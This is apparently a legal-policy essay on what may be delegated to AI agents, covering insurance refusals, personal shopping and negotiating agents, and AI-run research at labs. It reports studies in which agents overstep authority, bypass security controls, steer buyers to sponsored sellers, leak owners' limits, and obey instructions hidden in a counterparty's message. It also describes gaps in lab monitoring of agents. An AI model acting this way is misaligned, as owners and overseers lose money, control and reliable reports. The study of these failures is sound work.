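A patient who meets the terms of her policy has a right to payment, whereas nobody has a right to a grant from the hardship fund. This is a bigger difference from trust law than the treatment of approvals, because section 11(2) is mainly aimed at trustees who have a choice. If Ruth had left Tom a third of the fund at age 25, paying him on that birthday would be a ministerial act, because the trustees would have no choice to make.

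The broad wording of section 11(2) might cover even checking Tom's birth certificate, but the main reason for reserving distribution to trustees does not apply, because the question of his age has a right answer. Courts therefore treat mistakes about entitlement much more strictly than unwise choices. In *Eaves v Hickson* (1861), trustees paid the wrong people because of a forged marriage certificate. The court made the trustees replace whatever the trust could not recover from those responsible for the fraud or from the people who had received the money.

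American courts use a similar distinction for employers' benefit plans. In *Firestone v Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court drew on trust law to hold that judges should decide for themselves whether someone is entitled to a benefit, unless the plan gives its administrator discretion over eligibility or the meaning of its terms. If it does, judges usually ask only whether the administrator's decision was reasonable. Such a clause can therefore make the same refusal much harder to correct, which strengthens the case for having a person make the decision.

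Applying a clear rule to disputed facts is closer to administration than to distribution. Suppose Grace's policy pays for rehabilitation until she can climb stairs unaided. Her physiotherapist says she can, but her daughter says Grace fell on Tuesday. A second examination could settle the question, and an agent could arrange it, compare the records and estimate how likely each account is to be true.

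But the rule does not determine how sure the insurer must be before it pays. Suppose 100 patients each have a 70% chance of meeting the rule. If the insurer requires 80% certainty, it refuses all of them, and about 70 lose care they were entitled to. If it requires 50%, it pays for all of them, about 30 by mistake. More evidence about Grace's stairs can't show which of these errors is worse. Choosing the threshold is a distributive decision, so a person should make it, even if an agent then applies the threshold to every file.

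A vague rule leaves a similar choice to whoever applies it, as NEH's undefined DEI standard did. Two doctors might agree on every fact about Grace but disagree about whether a small improvement makes another week of therapy "medically necessary". An agent that settles that question is deciding how generous the policy is.

A factual error in a refusal may stand even though a court would have corrected it, because the patient may be ill or may not know that she can appeal. This is the best argument for reserving for humans the refusals that depend on facts as well as those that depend on judgement. The argument is weaker for facts that are easy to check, such as whether the policy had expired, and SB 1120 does not restrict those refusals.

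### Verdict on automated refusals and dismissals

An insurer may let an AI agent collect records, approve claims and apply rules that leave nothing to interpret. People should decide what counts as necessary care and how much doubt to accept, and a clinician should consider each refusal made on medical grounds. If claims are paid from a fixed budget, people should also decide the approvals or adopt a rule that settles them.

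The criteria give the wrong answer for platform work unless legislation corrects it. Uber runs its app for its own business and does not hold the power to suspend drivers on their behalf, so the gain-or-loss test does not protect them, even though a suspension can cost a driver her whole income. Where a state has enacted Article 10(5), the threshold question gives a better result because the platform may not delegate the decision to software. Elsewhere in the EU, drivers have to rely on Article 22. The same problem arises with an ordinary insurer that decides claims on its own behalf.

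The genuine-decision requirement also fails to exclude decisions made under pressure. A reviewer at naviHealth might have known that she had a choice, considered it carefully and still followed the prediction because she feared discipline. She would meet the requirement, although trust law would not accept a trustee who decided under such pressure. The directive's ban on punishing reviewers who override the software would be a sensible addition to the criteria.

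## A personal agent that buys and negotiates for its owner

The criteria protect people on whose behalf someone else holds a power. When an owner lets an AI agent spend her own money, she may be the only person to protect.

Suppose Hannah's agent does her shopping, answers her mail and haggles with her broadband company. It can read her inbox and pay from her current account. This week it is also selling her old bicycle. Trust law would let her delegate all of this, and also the choice of who gets any money she decides to give away.

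### Why an owner may delegate more than a trustee

Hannah's money is her own, unlike property held in trust. She may give £500 to charity, bet it on a horse or let her neighbour choose the charity, and no beneficiary can complain that she failed to use her own judgement. She can let an AI agent choose for the same reason.

English law gives owners an easy way to do this with human agents. Section 10 of the Powers of Attorney Act 1971 provides a short standard document, the general power of attorney, that authorises someone to do "anything which he can lawfully do by an attorney". It does not cover the owner's functions as a trustee, with an exception mainly for people who own land jointly. In *Re Heartfield* (2008), someone tried to delegate all their trustee functions in an enduring power of attorney, an older document for managing a person's property. The court struck out the clause.

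So if Daniel signed the standard document before a long trip, his attorney could sell Daniel's car but could not act for him as trustee of Ruth's trust without the separate power of attorney for trustees.

### What even an owner must do herself

Some decisions cannot be made by anyone else, even though the person holds the power for her own benefit. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets others make many decisions for an adult who cannot make them, but under section 27 it does not let anyone consent for that adult to marriage, sexual relations or the adoption of a child. Section 29 does the same for voting in public elections and referendums. The government's guidance page *Make decisions on behalf of someone* tells carers that they can "never" decide such things for someone else.

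These sections cover people who lack capacity, so they do not directly govern Hannah. But the case for letting someone else decide is strongest for people who lack capacity, and even then nobody may choose a woman's husband for her. It would therefore be odd to let software choose one for Hannah, who can decide for herself.

A will is personal in a weaker sense. According to the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Working Paper 10*, the Wills Act 1837 has long let another person sign a will in its maker's presence and at her direction. Signing is then a ministerial act, but she must still know and approve the will's contents. She can leave some choices to others, as Ruth did when she let her trustees choose among her grandchildren. An English court can also make a will for someone who has lost capacity, although it cannot vote for her.

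Delegating a personal act has different consequences from a trustee's wrongful delegation, which still takes effect. Under section 3.04(3) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, if an agent performs an act that is not delegable, the principal has not performed it. If Hannah's agent somehow cast her ballot, then under this rule she would not have voted.

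These acts have no obvious common feature. High stakes don't set them apart, because an attorney may sell a house worth £600,000 but may not cast one vote among forty thousand. Permanence doesn't either, because a marriage can end in divorce, while a family may never get back a house that an attorney has sold.

A better explanation is that the act has value only because this particular person chose it. Someone who marries Hannah is entitled to her consent, not to a good prediction of it. An election is supposed to count each citizen's choice once, and an attorney who voted on behalf of three relatives would have four votes. Shareholder votes are different because they come with property and one person may hold thousands of them, so the American Law Institute allows shareholders to vote by proxy.

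Adoption law fits this explanation. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* say that if a birth parent lacks the capacity to consent, the court applies the rules for dispensing with consent. The adoption may still go ahead, but the court doesn't treat the parent as having agreed to it. Wills fit less well, because a court can make one on a person's behalf. The formalities for wills probably exist more to prevent fraud, since the person best able to expose a forgery is dead.

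*Appointment Of Agent For Illegal Purposes*, part of an older American treatise on the site Chest of Books, also treats official duties as personal if someone was chosen to perform them. The reason is closer to that of trust law, because an official uses the power for other people.

Hannah's agent may compare the candidates' policies, remind her to post her ballot, and draft her will. She has to decide for herself how to vote and what the will provides.

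### Actual authority, implied authority and an extra $50

Within the large area that owners may delegate, agency law gives an agent actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This includes implied authority to take steps that the principal never mentioned but the task requires. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, gives the example of a mechanic asked to repair brakes. The mechanic needs no permission to pick up a particular socket wrench, but has no authority to open a laboratory and develop a new kind of brake.

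Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a principal who tells a human agent to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for up to $100. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, the agent may reasonably choose UPS, because the instruction left the choice of carrier open. Spending $150 would probably exceed the agent's authority, and the agent would have to pay the extra $50.

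Suppose Hannah, on a trip to New York, gives her AI agent the same instruction and it spends $150. The courier has delivered the document and wants payment. Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal is bound if her own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent could act for her. Hannah gave the agent her card and account, and the courier could not see the $100 limit. A court might instead treat the agent as a tool and the order as her own. Either way, she probably owes the courier the full $150.

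A human agent would then repay her $50, but an AI agent has no money. Cheong, Hua and colleagues add in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that it also has no reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it. Hannah bears the loss unless the supplier has agreed to cover such mistakes.

Riedl and Desai are more hopeful, because a bank can often reverse a card payment that an agent made without authority. This may work for the wrong goods, which Hannah could send back, but it is less likely to work against a courier that did exactly what it was asked. They also note that a purchase above the user's credit limit would fail, but a $5,000 limit would not have stopped the agent from overspending by $50. A card that refuses any payment over $100 would have stopped it, but if only the $150 service could deliver by 10 a.m., the document would not have arrived on time. Hannah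 should therefore tell the agent to ask her when it can't meet both conditions.

The agent's authority also depends on how the instruction is worded. Implied authority fills gaps in what the principal said but does not override a clear limit. "Up to $100" is a clear limit, whereas "around $100" might allow $110. If the principal sets no limit, what the agent may spend depends on the circumstances. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including fees, for a dozen eggs. That price might be reasonable during a shortage caused by bird flu, but hardly in an ordinary week.

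An agent can also cost its owner money while staying within its limit. In another of their examples, a user wants an item for under $500 and two sellers offer it, at $425 and $450. The agent buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user sees a purchase $50 under budget and never learns about the other offer. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models as shopping advisers, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

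A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. An owner may consent to the arrangement, but under the American Law Institute's rules her consent counts only if the agent has disclosed the facts that matter. Hannah's freedom to delegate everything therefore does not mean she has agreed to everything the agent's supplier might do.

### What people want to hand over

The law leaves most of the choice to owners, so it matters which tasks they want to keep for themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 everyday tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one randomly chosen task from each area and rated how much of it an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), assuming the AI could do all of it.

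| Area | Average score | Wanted AI to do all of it | Wanted AI to do none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% | not given |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% | 31.8% |
| All nine areas | not given | 15.0% | 16.0% |

Most answers fell between the extremes. Money divided people, with more than the average share at each end.

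Trust in the agent was the best predictor of what people would delegate. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 of a point more delegation, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. People who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Hannah may lawfully let her agent write to a friend whose mother has died, but she may feel that the letter is worth little unless she writes it herself.

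The survey answers show no clear equivalent of the line drawn by trust law. A task's effect on people the respondents cared about did not independently predict how much they would delegate. But the survey had no questions about powers held for others, so it can't show whether people would be more careful as trustees than as owners.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. The evidence that this is a general preference is limited. Of 2,156 usable written answers, 48% included a request for the AI to carry out the task and 66% included a request for it to help, but only 8.8% explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or a veto. Other respondents may have assumed they would have the final say.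 If so, an agent that follows instructions literally could give them less control than they expected.

### Where delegated tasks go wrong

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after people delegate tasks to AI agents. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 types.

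Wasted resources and badly timed stops made up the largest group of failures, at 29%. In just over half of these cases, the agent kept running without making progress. Another 15.7% concerned the limits of the agent's authority. Agents did work outside the task in 7.5% of the failures and took consequential steps without asking in 4.2%. Only 1.2% were complaints that an agent had asked unnecessarily.

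These shares measure what people post about, not how often each failure happens. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, the types they had met most often were not the most common ones on Reddit. Unprompted recall was also unreliable. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure.

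The users thought that more serious failures would be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures and among the hardest to notice. They were judging short written scenarios, and most of them were software engineers or researchers, but their answers suggest that an owner should not rely on noticing failures as they happen. For agents that overstepped their authority, the users often proposed changing the agent's permissions, which works whether or not anyone is watching.

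### Keeping to a mandate when bargaining

Hannah wants to sell her bicycle. She tells the agent to accept £300 or more without asking, to check with her about any offer between £250 and £300, and never to take less than £250. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 freely downloadable models on instructions of this form. The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, such as refund disputes, hospital bills and private sales. The other side follows a fixed program, so every model faces the same opponent. A simulated owner answers requests for approval and sometimes raises the minimum partway through.

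A model succeeded if it reached an acceptable deal, or walked away when none was possible, without going below the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential facts. The best model succeeded in 75% of the scenarios and the weakest in 6%. A simple program that followed careful rules scored 92%, so the task was achievable. Across all models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach.

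Of the 17 models, 16 revealed the owner's limit more often than they broke it. In one dispute, an internet company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would need at least $145, and the company settled at $145.

Suppose the best price a faithful agent could get for Hannah's bicycle is £350. The careful program captured 70% of the possible gain on average, which here would mean a sale at £320. When Liu added one sentence stating the owner's minimum, the gain fell to zero, which would mean a sale at Hannah's minimum of £250. The sentence would cost her £70 without breaking any spending limit. Real buyers may take less advantage of such a slip than Liu's buying program, which was designed to offer exactly the minimum once it was disclosed.

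After the owner raised the minimum, 13% of the agreements the models reached met the old minimum but not the new one. In the scenarios where the other side hid an instruction in its message, such as a demand for a passport number, the models obeyed it between 5% and 57% of the time.

The largest of these models were much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and Liu ran them with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, so Hannah's agent might do far better. But in a trial with one model, software that blocked unauthorised deals stopped nearly all of them and did not prevent disclosures, because it did not read the messages. That result should hold for stronger models too. Hannah can protect her minimum more simply by not telling the agent what it is. If she tells it only to ask her about any offer under £300, it can't reveal that she would take £250.

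### The same agent for a club and for a parent

Hannah is also treasurer of a cycling club, which has a spare bicycle to sell. Her father, George, has dementia and no longer rides his bicycle. Years ago he signed a lasting power of attorney, which lets her manage his property now that he can't. The three bicycles are the same model, and the agent could send the same emails about each. But the threshold question has a different answer for each bicycle, because Hannah holds the power to sell her own for herself, the club's for its members and George's for him.

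| What the agent does | Hannah's bicycle | The club's | George's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises it and reports the offers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses which offer to accept | Yes | Yes, if the committee agrees | Doubtful without permission |
| Decides who should receive £100 of the proceeds | Yes | No, unless the club's rules allow it | No |

A treasurer is an agent of the club, and *Duty Of Agent To Obey Instructions* (Chest of Books) gives the traditional rule that agents may use clerks but may not delegate their discretionary duties. Permission to delegate can be implied. In *Planters' & Farmers' National Bank v. First National Bank* (1876), the Supreme Court of North Carolina accepted a substitute where the agent could not reasonably do the work alone, or where people in that business were known to use one. Clubs have long relied on banks to move their money, but few members yet expect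 an AI agent to bargain for them. If using one becomes normal, treasurers may need no special permission. For now, Hannah can ask the committee for permission at its next meeting.

George can no longer give permission. Under the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, an attorney may take expert advice but usually can't delegate "any decisions that rely on their discretion" unless the donor authorised it. A limited exception covers tasks the donor would not have expected the attorney to do in person. That might include selling an old bicycle, but not George's house. If the power of attorney doesn't address delegation, Hannah can ask the Court of Protection for extra authority.

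If the £100 gift comes from her own money, Hannah may tell the agent to send it to whichever relative seems to need it most. She has little freedom to give away George's money, because the 2005 Act lets attorneys make only reasonable gifts to his family and friends on occasions such as birthdays, and to charities he might have supported. She can't give the agent a wider choice than she has herself.

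Hannah should not run all three sales through one agent with one memory and one payment account. The Code requires her to keep accounts for George and usually to keep his money separate from hers. Information can also leak between roles. The models in Liu's test revealed sensitive facts in 3% to 33% of scenarios, and an agent with access to the reason George had stopped cycling might mention it to a buyer of the club's bicycle. Using three separate agents, each with its own files and a card with a spending limit, would make it harder to mix the money or leak information.

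### Verdict on the personal agent

Hannah may let the agent shop, answer her mail, bargain with her own money and even choose who receives her gifts. She may not let it vote, marry or settle the terms of her will for her. When she acts for the club or for George, the agent may do the routine work, but she needs permission before letting it make choices that they entrusted to her.

The four tests are too permissive in George's case. Investment passes them, so under them Hannah could hand his savings to an AI agent, much as Daniel and Priya may do with Ruth's. The Code allows her to take investment advice, but it generally doesn't allow her to let someone else make the decisions. Parliament relaxed that rule for trustees in 2000, but attorneys are still bound by a rule close to the old one. Anyone who holds a power for another person should therefore check which body of law governs it before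 relying on the line in section 11(2).

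## AI agents that run research at AI companies

AI agents now do much of the research that leads up to an AI company's decision about what its next model will be like. Hannah knows on whose behalf she is selling each bicycle, but it is harder to say on whose behalf the company makes that decision.

Pistillo and colleagues call this transfer of research to agents "Handoff". They distinguish between doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. These decisions include setting the direction of research and authorising major steps, such as training a large model. Trust law would place few restrictions on letting an agent write code, but much stricter ones on letting it authorise its own successor.

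### How much of the research agents lead

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share was above 90% by November. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

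Anthropic uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI to measure how independently agents work. The scale runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5.

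A Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated these shares. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded how automated it was. If the grader overestimates automation, it probably did so for February too, so the rise is more reliable than the exact level.

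At level 4, people still make the request and approve the result, so the 26% does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's projects. An average also may not show how the work is spread. If a company had 100 lines of research with 100 tasks each, agents could lead 26% of the work by leading 26 tasks in every line, or by leading every task in 26 lines and none in the rest. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

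Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

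Anthropic's 26% is a share of tasks, while Kavukcuoglu's account is a judgement about what caused the improvement, so the two can't be compared directly. A lab that lets AI lead only a few tasks might still speed up a great deal if those tasks had been delaying everything else.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.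 Other researchers therefore can't properly check the estimate.

### Doing the work and reviewing it

Under the trust-law line, a company could delegate nearly all the hands-on research, even when it is difficult, because writing code and running experiments are administrative functions. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People set the goal and the measure in advance, so anyone can check the result.

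*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats this kind of checking as central to delegation. If a computer can verify a result, the principal needs little trust in whoever produced it, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is an extreme example of the first case. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them, but nobody had to read them to check the result because a computer verified it.

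Most research comes with no proof that it is correct, so somebody has to review it. Agents may check one another's work, but people at the company, like trustees who delegate, remain responsible for finding out whether the checking is any good.

Agents already do much of the checking at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. It is therefore useful alongside other checks but would be a poor replacement for them.

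Other automated systems look for harmful behaviour and flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week. About 50 of these reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity in this way. This figure doesn't count the results that researchers read from agents they are directing.

A random sample of 50 transcripts has a 92% chance of including a fault that affects 5% of transcripts, but only about a 0.5% chance of including one that affects one in 10,000. Anthropic instead sends people the highest-priority flags, which suits rare and serious faults as long as the automated ranking is good. Reviewers would learn more about the ranking if they also read some of the lowest-ranked transcripts.

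### Setting the direction

People at AI companies still set the broad direction of research, but agents have begun to choose the experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

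The arrangement resembles investment under a policy statement, where trustees can let a fund manager pick the shares. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents decided how to get a high score. By the same reasoning, a research director can let an agent pick the experiments.

The comparison gets weaker as the goal gets broader. We can check whether a fund manager told to earn 3% income has done so, but a team told to "make the model safer" first has to decide which dangers count. An agent that assigns half the team's computers to preventing cyberattacks and none to preventing bad medical advice has decided which of those dangers matters more, and that is not only a technical question.

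Evidence that agents have good research judgement doesn't settle who should make such choices. Anthropic asked Claude models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall. It also compared only ways of reaching a goal that somebody had already chosen.

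### Choosing a successor

If an AI company holds its powers for other people, the four tests apply. Under the authority test, people should decide who gets the power to make reserved decisions.

A company may use a new model to grade other models, review code and propose what to train next, which may give the model considerable power in practice. Whoever chooses the model therefore influences many later decisions. This is probably also why English trustees can't let an agent appoint a new trustee.

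The analogy with appointing trustees works best when a company deploys a model. An agent could train three models, test them and recommend one, much as a solicitor may suggest new trustees, and a person would then choose which to deploy. Until then, a trained model has no authority over anyone. A company that uses the model only to answer questions about broadband bills has not appointed anything like a trustee.

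The analogy does not extend to training. Daniel and Priya must accept a new trustee's character as it is, whereas a developer shapes a model's behaviour through the data it uses and the answers it rewards. If an agent made all those choices, the three candidates could share a tendency that no person had wanted, and choosing among them would not remove it. Trust law has no rule about this because nobody designs trustees. The policy statement is probably the nearest guide. People could approve a written account of how the model should behave and the tests it must pass, and let agents generate the data and tune the settings.

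Changing a model also replaces more decision-makers at once than changing a trustee does. If Daniel retires, Priya stays, and she can refuse to go along with the new trustee's bad ideas. A company that moves 30,000 agents to a new model replaces all of them at once, and they may all make the same mistakes. It could first move only 300 agents and compare their work with that of the rest. Switching back to the old model is easier than removing a trustee, but it would not repair any other model the company had already trained on the new model's output.

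### Sub-agents and wider access

Leila manages a research team at the company. She gives an agent 1,000 hours of computing time to find out why a model gets dates wrong. The agent starts ten sub-agents to test different explanations.

Trustees may let their agent appoint a substitute only where that is reasonably necessary. Applied strictly, this rule would usually stop Leila's agent from using sub-agents, which save time but are rarely necessary, since the agent could test the ten explanations one after another. The ban would bring little benefit, because a sub-agent that runs the same model is more like a second member of staff at the same firm than an outside firm to which a fund manager passes the work.

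The reach test allows sub-agents if the principal agrees and none of them has more authority than the original agent. That exception is too loose because it limits each sub-agent but not the group. If the agent gives each of its ten sub-agents the same 1,000-hour allowance, together they can use 10,000 hours. If each of the ten starts ten more, and each of those starts another ten, Leila has 1,110 sub-agents. The limit should therefore apply to the whole group, with one shared budget and a maximum number of levels of sub-agents.

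Instructions can also change as agents pass them down a chain. Tomašev and colleagues describe giving an agent the sole task of finding other agents, which they call "delegating the act of delegation itself". If each agent passes on any request that breaks no clear rule, a small misunderstanding at the top can spread far down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues would have agents stop and question ambiguous requests. They would also let an agent delegate work only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent would have to split the work further.

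A contested choice remains after a task is split into smaller parts. An agent asked which of a model's faults matters most can break the question into ten counts that a computer can check, such as how often the model gets a date or a drug dose wrong. Someone must still decide how much a wrong dose matters compared with a wrong date, and whoever decides that is answering the original question.

Leila should also be able to trace every sub-agent back to what she approved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that a system permitted an agent to act, but not what legal authority the agent had or whether anyone had validly granted it. The paper proposes a register that ties each AI system to an identified legal person.

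An agent's reach grows with its resources as well as its helpers. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop future Gemini models. The agents are administering a budget if people decide how large that share is, but agents that can enlarge their own share are extending their authority, a decision the reach test reserves for people. Because research depends heavily on computing power, Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose how much of it their agents can allocate without approval.

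### Decisions that companies keep

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a reporting standard under which companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as those about large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. A fuller list might also include public releases and any weakening of agent oversight. The tests support reserving most of these decisions for people, though not always for the same reasons.

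| Decision | What the tests imply if the company holds its powers for others |
|---|---|
| Start a large training run | People approve the aims if the model may later have authority. Cost alone is not a reason. |
| Deploy a model internally | People decide if it will direct research or supervise other agents. |
| Release a model to the public | People decide if the release helps some of those for whom the company acts at the expense of others. |
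| Weaken the oversight of agents | People decide. |
| Shut down an agent or a training run | People decide whether to retire it, but software should be able to pause it. |

The authority test has a fault when applied to shutdowns. It covers removing a decision-maker as well as appointing one, so a literal reading would make every emergency stop wait for a person. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A pause usually does much less harm than an agent can do in that time. A company can let software pause a run and have a person decide whether to resume it.

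It is less clear what companies have promised. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that companies are increasingly handing deployment decisions to agents, but in the body of their report they write that people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make these decisions. The second claim is better supported, since it rests on Anthropic's safety policy and a statement by OpenAI.

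A company that reserves a decision for humans today may not have committed to doing so in future. Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions companies would reserve for humans however capable their agents became. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but did not name them. Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu said Google would never fully drop human oversight. Google could keep that promise and still let an agent authorise every training run, as long as a person monitored it.

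Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This would help show who makes each decision, but would not by itself reserve any for a person.

Companies have a strong incentive to delegate more to agents. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so they could run up to five times as fast without the waits. But most of those waits are probably for routine instructions, and reserving a short list of decisions for people would cause few of them. If people need two days to authorise a 60-day training run, the approval adds about 3% to the time. That share will rise as research gets faster, because the same two days would add a third to a six-day run.

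### Whose powers are they?

All this assumed that the company holds its powers for other people, and it is not obvious who they are.

Directors of an ordinary company run it mainly for the benefit of its shareholders. If only the shareholders' interests count, the tests reserve very little for the board. Releasing a new model may change the value of every share, but it doesn't favour one shareholder over another. The authority test then reserves little too, because it covers the choice of who makes distributive decisions, and there are hardly any such decisions. Company law or the company's own rules might still prevent the board from letting an agent authorise a training run.

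If the company holds some of its powers for its users, how it divides computing among them matters. Products such as ChatGPT already use automatic routers to set how much computing each request gets. In a shortage, a rule that gave paying customers the best model and everyone else a weaker one would determine who gains and who loses, so humans should set it.

If the company acts for the public, the tests rule out delegating many more functions to AI agents. A model might help a million patients understand their treatment and also make it easier to break into hospital computers. Releasing it would benefit some members of the public and endanger others. The authority test would cover choosing any model that helps make such release decisions.

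The best argument for this last answer is that the public may suffer if something goes wrong, but people who bear a risk are not always beneficiaries. If Ruth's flat caught fire, the neighbours might lose their homes. The law gives them some protection against careless owners, but Daniel and Priya do not hold the flat for the neighbours. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026, which alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A win for the state would show that OpenAI failed in its duties towards the public, but not that it must use its models for the public's benefit.

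A company's legal form may not settle which decisions a person must make. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. The law does not rank these, so the threshold question has no clear answer. A legislature could provide one by listing the decisions that a person must make, as California did for refusals of medical care.

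### What administrative law adds

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, starts from American administrative law, which does not depend on finding a beneficiary. It governs public agencies, which usually know more about their subject than the legislators who created them and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo sees the same two problems when people use AI to help govern AI.

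Under this model, a legislature may delegate a decision if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. It may delegate "major questions", those of great importance, only if it does so explicitly. The agency must consider the evidence and give its real reasons, not ones it thought of afterwards. Courts then check how the agency reached its decision, even where they lack the expertise to judge the decision itself. People whom a new rule would affect can usually comment on it first.

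Caputo applies this to the thresholds at which companies test models for dangerous abilities. Suppose Leila's company tells an agent to find every model that could help an amateur attack a hospital's computers, even if half of the full tests prove unnecessary. The agent proposes a full test for any model that scores above 60 on a quick test. Its explanation leaves out an earlier model that scored 45 and proved dangerous. Leila could not have designed the quick test herself, but she can notice the omission and send the proposal back. Caputo suggests that an accountable person might still need to make the final decision on such a threshold.

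The company could delegate more when allocating red-teaming work, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Caputo thinks an agent might allocate it better than people, provided that the agent explains its choices and a person approves any very large shift.

Trust law usually lets trustees keep their reasons for a discretionary decision private. It also gives little weight to how important a decision is, whereas the major-questions rule in administrative law would single out the release of a powerful model because of its consequences. Public comment, also part of administrative law, gives a voice to people who bear the risk but would not count as beneficiaries under trust law.

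The model is less effective inside a company because Congress, the agency and the courts are separate bodies, while an AI company might write the principle, run the agent and judge the agent's reasons itself. Outside reviewers can help only if they see enough and can report what they find. METR could not publish most of its best evidence, and a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped from the review partway through, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

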